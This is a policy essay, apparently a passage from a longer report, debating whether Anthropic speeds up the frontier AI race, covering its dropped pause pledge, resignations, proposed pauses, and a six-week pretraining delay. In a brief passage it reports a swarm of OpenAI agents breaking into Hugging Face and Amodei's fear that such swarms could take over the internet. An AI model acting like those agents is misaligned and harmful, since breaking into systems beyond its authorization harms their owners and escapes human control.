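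*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* concludes that it does, at least a little. The writer cannot see how racing to automate research makes sense unless Anthropic expects to gain a real lead, and doubts that it will. A company in that position would keep finding reasons to delay stopping, because someone more dangerous would always be close behind. It would also struggle to find harmless work for all its capabilities researchers.

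There is no proof that Anthropic influenced the others. OpenAI and Google would want AI that does AI research even if Anthropic did not exist, because such AI would make their own products better and cheaper to develop.

### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He quit partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic than without it. He published his letter about three months later, on 26 November 2026, and updated the letter on 1 December, the day after Amodei announced new safety measures.

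He thinks the company selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he does not accuse it of bad faith. He argues that the trouble comes from their shared belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. That belief creates an altruistic case for keeping the company ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. He was disturbed by how much it took to make any decision that risked falling behind. One example on Calvin's list is Anthropic's comment, after a White House accord on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better.

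Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and now considers progress towards recursive self-improvement desirable. He joined the company seven months after Claude 3's release, so the early part of this history is presumably second-hand.

Much of Anthropic's case for pushing ahead also rests on its distrust of others to lead, so the more charitably it views them, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. Zarkesh says motivated reasoning affects individuals too. He found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and he saw the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he had left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media.

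Zarkesh thinks this attitude has held back cooperation, both with American rivals and with China. In November OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which companies normally guard closely. He calls this "a true olive branch", though he concedes that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its competitive position, and that loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he criticises Amodei for giving the disclosure only one sentence and wants Amodei and Altman to talk more. He also gives Anthropic considerable credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation, its outside evaluators and its decision to delay its next large training run.

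Jacob Coxon had described a similar trap when he resigned in September. Vesti.az's *Они действительно боятся того, что создают* reports his view that people at Anthropic understand the dangers better than people at OpenAI do, and that this understanding keeps them building the technology because they think somebody else will build it if they don't.

Two former employees are good witnesses to a company's culture, but its staff can have a motive to think badly of rivals and still be right about them. CA23 (2026), who severely criticizes Anthropic in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, still considers its models obviously less misaligned, in ordinary ways, than OpenAI's. Zarkesh also offers no measurement to support his claim that Anthropic "significantly accelerated" the race. Even so, if he is right about the culture, people at Anthropic will tend to overrate the company's advantage in alignment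 and underrate how much it speeds up the race. A commenter on *When AI builds itself* argues that the case for racing depends on weighing those two things correctly.

### The promise to pause

Zarkesh gives two examples of Anthropic dropping safety policies because of competition. Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep business customers' data, and then reversed that decision. It also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

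He is right that Anthropic made the commitment and later removed it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates the change to 24 February 2026.

He is also right about the reason. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*,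 the company cites "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

But the old promise already had an exception. Under a footnote in the October 2024 version, reproduced in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Yet a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, in several years of conversations, Anthropic employees had definitely not described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The written exception and the spoken assurances may both be real, which would explain why Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments.

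A defence of the change, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old policy had "perverse effects" and that neither version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, outside review and a safety roadmap.

Anthropic has kept a narrower promise to pause, which applies only if it judges that it is leading the race. The contents of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July 2026, still list an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company in the lead could use that lead to pause, but the promise does not bind Anthropic in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

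### Under a month of lead

CA23 expects the race to be close. It argues that Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause for as long as its lead lasts, and that "the current situation" suggests a lead of less than a month. This estimate assumes that the competition will be as close at the danger point as it is today. Parekh's comparison, published the same week, gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the same score. Public scores are an imperfect guide, because both companies have stronger unreleased models, and a breakthrough in automated research could put one company ahead. But suppose CA23 is right and Anthropic spends a full month on alignment. If its racing has brought the danger point six months closer, that month has to be worth more than the six earlier months lost for the racing to have improved safety.

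Faster progress also shortens a lead measured in months. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluator METR used OpenAI's published figures to calculate that loss on the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. If capabilities sped up by the same factor at every company, a gap that once took a rival seven months to close would now take one month. Loss is not the same as capability, so this is only a rough indication of how much a lead may have shrunk.

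METR's result shows that progress sped up at OpenAI, but not that Anthropic caused it. OpenAI may have found better methods, bought more computing power or had its own models do more of the research. It may have done so because of Anthropic, because of Google or for the money, and the published losses would look the same in each case. Evidence of the cause would have to come from records of the companies' decisions, such as OpenAI moving staff or bringing forward a training run in response to something Anthropic did.

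### What rivals would have done anyway

Defenders of Anthropic can reply to all these charges that somebody else would have raced just as fast. OpenAI started the chatbot boom without help from a Claude release. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and worked on the same problems with more computing power. The loss in the opening example would then be close to zero instead of six months, and almost any extra lead would be worth having.

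Even if others would have raced without Anthropic, they might have reached the danger point later. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong, when in the real world it often matters how strong a force is. Anthropic may have brought the danger point closer by two weeks or by a year, and both are compatible with the claim that powerful AI was coming anyway.

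Defenders also can't rely too heavily on this reply, because their own case, Amodei's "race to the top", works only if other companies copy Anthropic. Anyone who accepts that influence but denies that Anthropic speeds up the race, as Amodei himself concedes it does, has to explain why OpenAI and Google would copy its safety practices but ignore its models.

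## What the critics want instead, and the case for staying in front

If Anthropic can make its rivals speed up, it may also be able to make them slow down. The critics disagree about how it should try. Their proposals range from a worldwide treaty to a single company shutting down, and people who want careful developers to stay in front object to each one for a different reason.

### A pause that everyone joins

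PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the development of more capable frontier models. Developers say they can't stop because somebody else would overtake them, and a treaty that stopped everyone at once would remove that reason. In Grace's game with an even chance of doom, such an agreement could hold as long as each side could check that the other was complying.

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns* presented this as a public plea for a pause. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, called it "a cry for help" and said any treaty had to include China and every other technologically advanced nation.

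ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, read the same text and reached the opposite view. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* says the wording is deliberately vague, meant to signal concern to worried people and speed to investors. When CNN asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether the company wanted the industry to slow or pause, Clark began by saying that Anthropic had built amazingly powerful technology and was "going to keep building it."

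ControlAI reads the wording correctly, because wanting the option to pause is different from wanting a pause. Anthropic also said a meaningful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier ..." to stop on the same terms, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It did not think this "necessarily impossible in principle", but said that such arrangements had taken decades to build for other technologies and "We don't have that long."

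The best objection to a treaty is that it would be hard to verify. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have much more trouble finding research that lets a smaller one do the same job. The objection that there is too little time is weaker when a frontier company makes it, because the time available depends partly on how fast those companies choose to go. If inspections would take five years to set up and dangerous AI is two years away, that is a reason to start slowing down before the inspections are ready.

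### What a year or two would buy

Grace's case for delay doesn't depend on a complete or permanent stop. In her 2022 essay, she pointed out that countries have held back from valuable technologies before, sometimes without a treaty. Hardly anyone pursues human genetic engineering, for instance, although it might make a country more competitive.

Grace has since become more emphatic. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. Badly designed rules often just slow things down by accident, which she considers a minor harm. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to keep it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear that it would to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again.

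The reply is that delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The loss from delay would be serious, but it has a rough ceiling, because about 60 million of the world's eight billion or so people die each year. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it, counting only the lives of people now living, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two now could reduce the risk greatly, so on his own estimates the cures are not a strong reason to hurry. His better reason is that China may not slow down if America does.

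### Tool AI

Tegmark would let most of the AI industry continue. In *The Hopium Wars*, he proposed that countries build "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, but hold off on AGI until someone knows how to control it. Governments would enforce this through national safety standards, and developers would have to show that a system met them before releasing it. The United States and China would each adopt standards out of self-interest because, he argues, the race to AGI is a suicide race that neither gains by winning.

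Tool AI is defined as "controllable", which makes it safe by definition but does not help anyone tell which systems belong in the category. Amodei could accept this definition without changing his plans, because he believes AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Tegmark's main addition is to put the burden of proof on the developer. But a regulator would still have to decide what counts as proof, and even people who want to pause AI doubt that anyone can do this well yet. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, because that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But he expects endless disputes over individual decisions, given the state of the science of risk assessment. His group prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could in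 principle measure that without deciding whether a particular model is safe.

If the first AGI is a hybrid of several programs, as Tegmark expects, a regulator might also approve each program as a tool before a customer combines them into an AGI.

### Stopping alone

A company can shut down by itself, without the government action that treaties and standards need. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a frontier ai company should shut down*, argues that this would not only remove a competitor but also make the danger much harder for policymakers to ignore, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be announcing that nobody knew how to make its product safe. Anthropic has replied to this kind of proposal that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that it thinks the world needs.

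Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether quitting can influence the industry. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that within a couple of weeks Amodei called on the frontier companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis supported it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. The resignation may have changed what the heads of the industry were willing to say in public. The timing may also have been a coincidence, since Amodei instead cited how fast AI had advanced since about the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

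In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a general case for quitting in an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The obvious worry is that if the people most concerned about safety leave, the company will keep building with a less careful staff. The fiftieth resignation will also attract much less attention than the first.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a version of the unilateral pause that avoids some of these drawbacks. One company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too, but keep its staff and move them to alignment and products. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would invite others to join, and if nobody did, it would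 start training again.

This limits the loss to a few months of lead and gives rivals who say they would stop if others did a chance to prove it. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do, because keeping that promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about what competitors are doing, which companies seldom do. His own plan has some of the same problem, since the company that paused would still have to judge whether its rivals had joined it or were just between training runs.

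Nate Soares asks for less than any of this. He accepts that a company might race because it thinks it has no choice, but says it must then also do all it can to change the circumstances that leave it no choice. Anthropic can point to Amodei's call for a slowdown and his support for legislation and for talks with China. But Amodei also says a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible. A company that regretted having to race would want a pause if one were feasible, and Amodei, who expects great benefits from AI and thinks it can be made safe, does not seem to see racing that way.

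### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can change how its rivals behave. His main example is hiring. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes apply the same pressure.

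Amodei defended this record in October 2026 against criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had written that Anthropic's answer to the backlash over its leaked AI safety bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

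Anthropic's biggest sacrifice was probably its decision to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release until June, though it already had them in February. Amodei thinks this likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. Anthropic turned away firms under Chinese control, and Amodei cited its role in SB 53, California's AI safety law.

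These decisions are good evidence against the charge that Anthropic's concern for safety is only marketing. They are much weaker evidence on whether the company is speeding up AI development. Safeguards against biological weapons make a model less dangerous to sell, but they don't slow development of the next one. Even the Mythos delay mainly affected customers, because a company can use a model for its own research while keeping it off the market. Calvin's complaints about chips, computing deals and automated research concern this progress toward new models.

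Critics also doubt that voluntary restraint will last. Amodei has compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Amodei has slightly relaxed his view of how far ahead a company must be. In October he said that the strategy works only if the company is at the frontier. In a footnote to his November essay, he wrote that it still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That helps the critics, because third place might be better if a company there could get half the influence while adding much less to the race. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Amodei's evidence for the influence is mostly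 his own experience of recruiting.

### "Against SURA"

The most developed argument for keeping careful companies ahead came from an outsider, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In October 2026 he published *Against SURA*, which stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines SURA, in a passage quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), as the view that companies, countries and employees should each stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, and that employees should quit even if they work on alignment.

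Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where it failed and people fell back on something else. He calls the fallback Plan C, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
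3. They spend the pause making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

His objection to SURA is that it sacrifices Plan C for a slightly better chance at Plan A, or perhaps for no better chance at all. If the careful companies stop now and the treaty never comes, the companies still building will be the ones that care least. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that monitoring and delays cost money, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. He also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

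The second step matters most for the dispute about leads, because companies that pause together can have a much longer lead than any one of them. A company that pauses alone has only until its nearest rival catches up, and CA23 puts Anthropic's lead at under a month. If that rival pauses too, they have until the first developer outside the agreement catches up. Amodei's November essay gives figures for both leads.

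| Who pauses | Who catches up first | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | Rarely more than a few months |
| All the leading American companies | A Chinese company | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The Mythos models fit the second row. Anthropic had them in February. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws.

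A joint lead is fragile, though, because if one American company near the front refuses to join, the time available shrinks to the gap between that company and the leader. The extra months come more from the agreement than from anybody's speed, so this part of the plan gives Anthropic little reason to outrun OpenAI. Both companies have a reason to start negotiating now, as Zarkesh wants, because racing hard against each other could make a later agreement less likely.

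Mowshowitz concedes what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that although a global pause is the best plan, many of the good outcomes will have to come from something else. But he disputes the trade-off. He isn't sure, but he thinks a moderate campaign for companies to stop would probably help even Plan C, because people who resign and raise the alarm also make the remaining companies and governments take alignment more seriously.

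Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Plan C is basically the same as cruder calls for American dominance. The reasoning in both is that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first. He borrows Alexander's own earlier distinction between weapons that favour the side that is right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. He puts racing with violence because any company or country that trusts itself can follow Plan C.

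Alexander answered that he had asked for a mutual pause first and a pause among careful companies second, and accepted that the companies might fail to agree. But he denied that the better side should then surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would end all human life, and a country races to build that many so it can disarm a worse country doing the same.

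The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine, so Alexander is describing an arms race. The countries in Pace's analogy endanger everyone no matter who wins, which is much closer to a suicide race. Neither set can persuade someone who disagrees about how likely a careful company is to lose control of what it builds.

SURA's demand that alignment researchers quit as well is harder to defend than the rest of what it asks. Joe Carlsmith, for example, spent nearly seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about AI systems that seek power or scheme against their developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it. Somebody at a frontier company will decide what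 its models value, and a person can want that done well while thinking that the company should not exist. But respected safety researchers also improve the company's reputation by working there, which helps it recruit other people to work on capabilities, as Zarkesh's career suggests.

### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation. Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. It wanted to improve both, including how it protected the model's weights, the numbers that someone would have to steal to copy it. No incident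 prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the delay into their forecasting model and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The effect is small because only the pretraining run waits. Research and development continue, and the run can use any improved methods when it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

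The same forecasters expect more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to develop the next ones. Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will experiment with 14 days.

| Waiting period, if kept up throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
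| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A waiting period achieves more because it interrupts recursive self-improvement with each new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens only once.

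Critics can fairly say that an unusually visible act of restraint by a frontier company has hardly changed when AI will become dangerous. They can also question how much Anthropic gave up. If its research loses only a few days, its research lead probably shrinks by only a few days too, even if its next product comes out six weeks late.

But Amodei's stated purpose was to gain time for security and alignment, and six weeks of that work in exchange for two or three days of lost progress looks like a good trade for a company that wants to be careful and stay in front. A commenter on the announcement, RogerDearnaley, added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Defenders can take this as evidence that the company will voluntarily give up some of its lead, which CA23 and Zarkesh give reasons to doubt. It is weaker evidence that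 Anthropic would stop for as long as its lead lasted when the next model might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The delay also doesn't test Irving's idea that one company's pause could lead others to pause. Anthropic did not make the length of the delay depend on what OpenAI or Google did, and it plans to start training in January.
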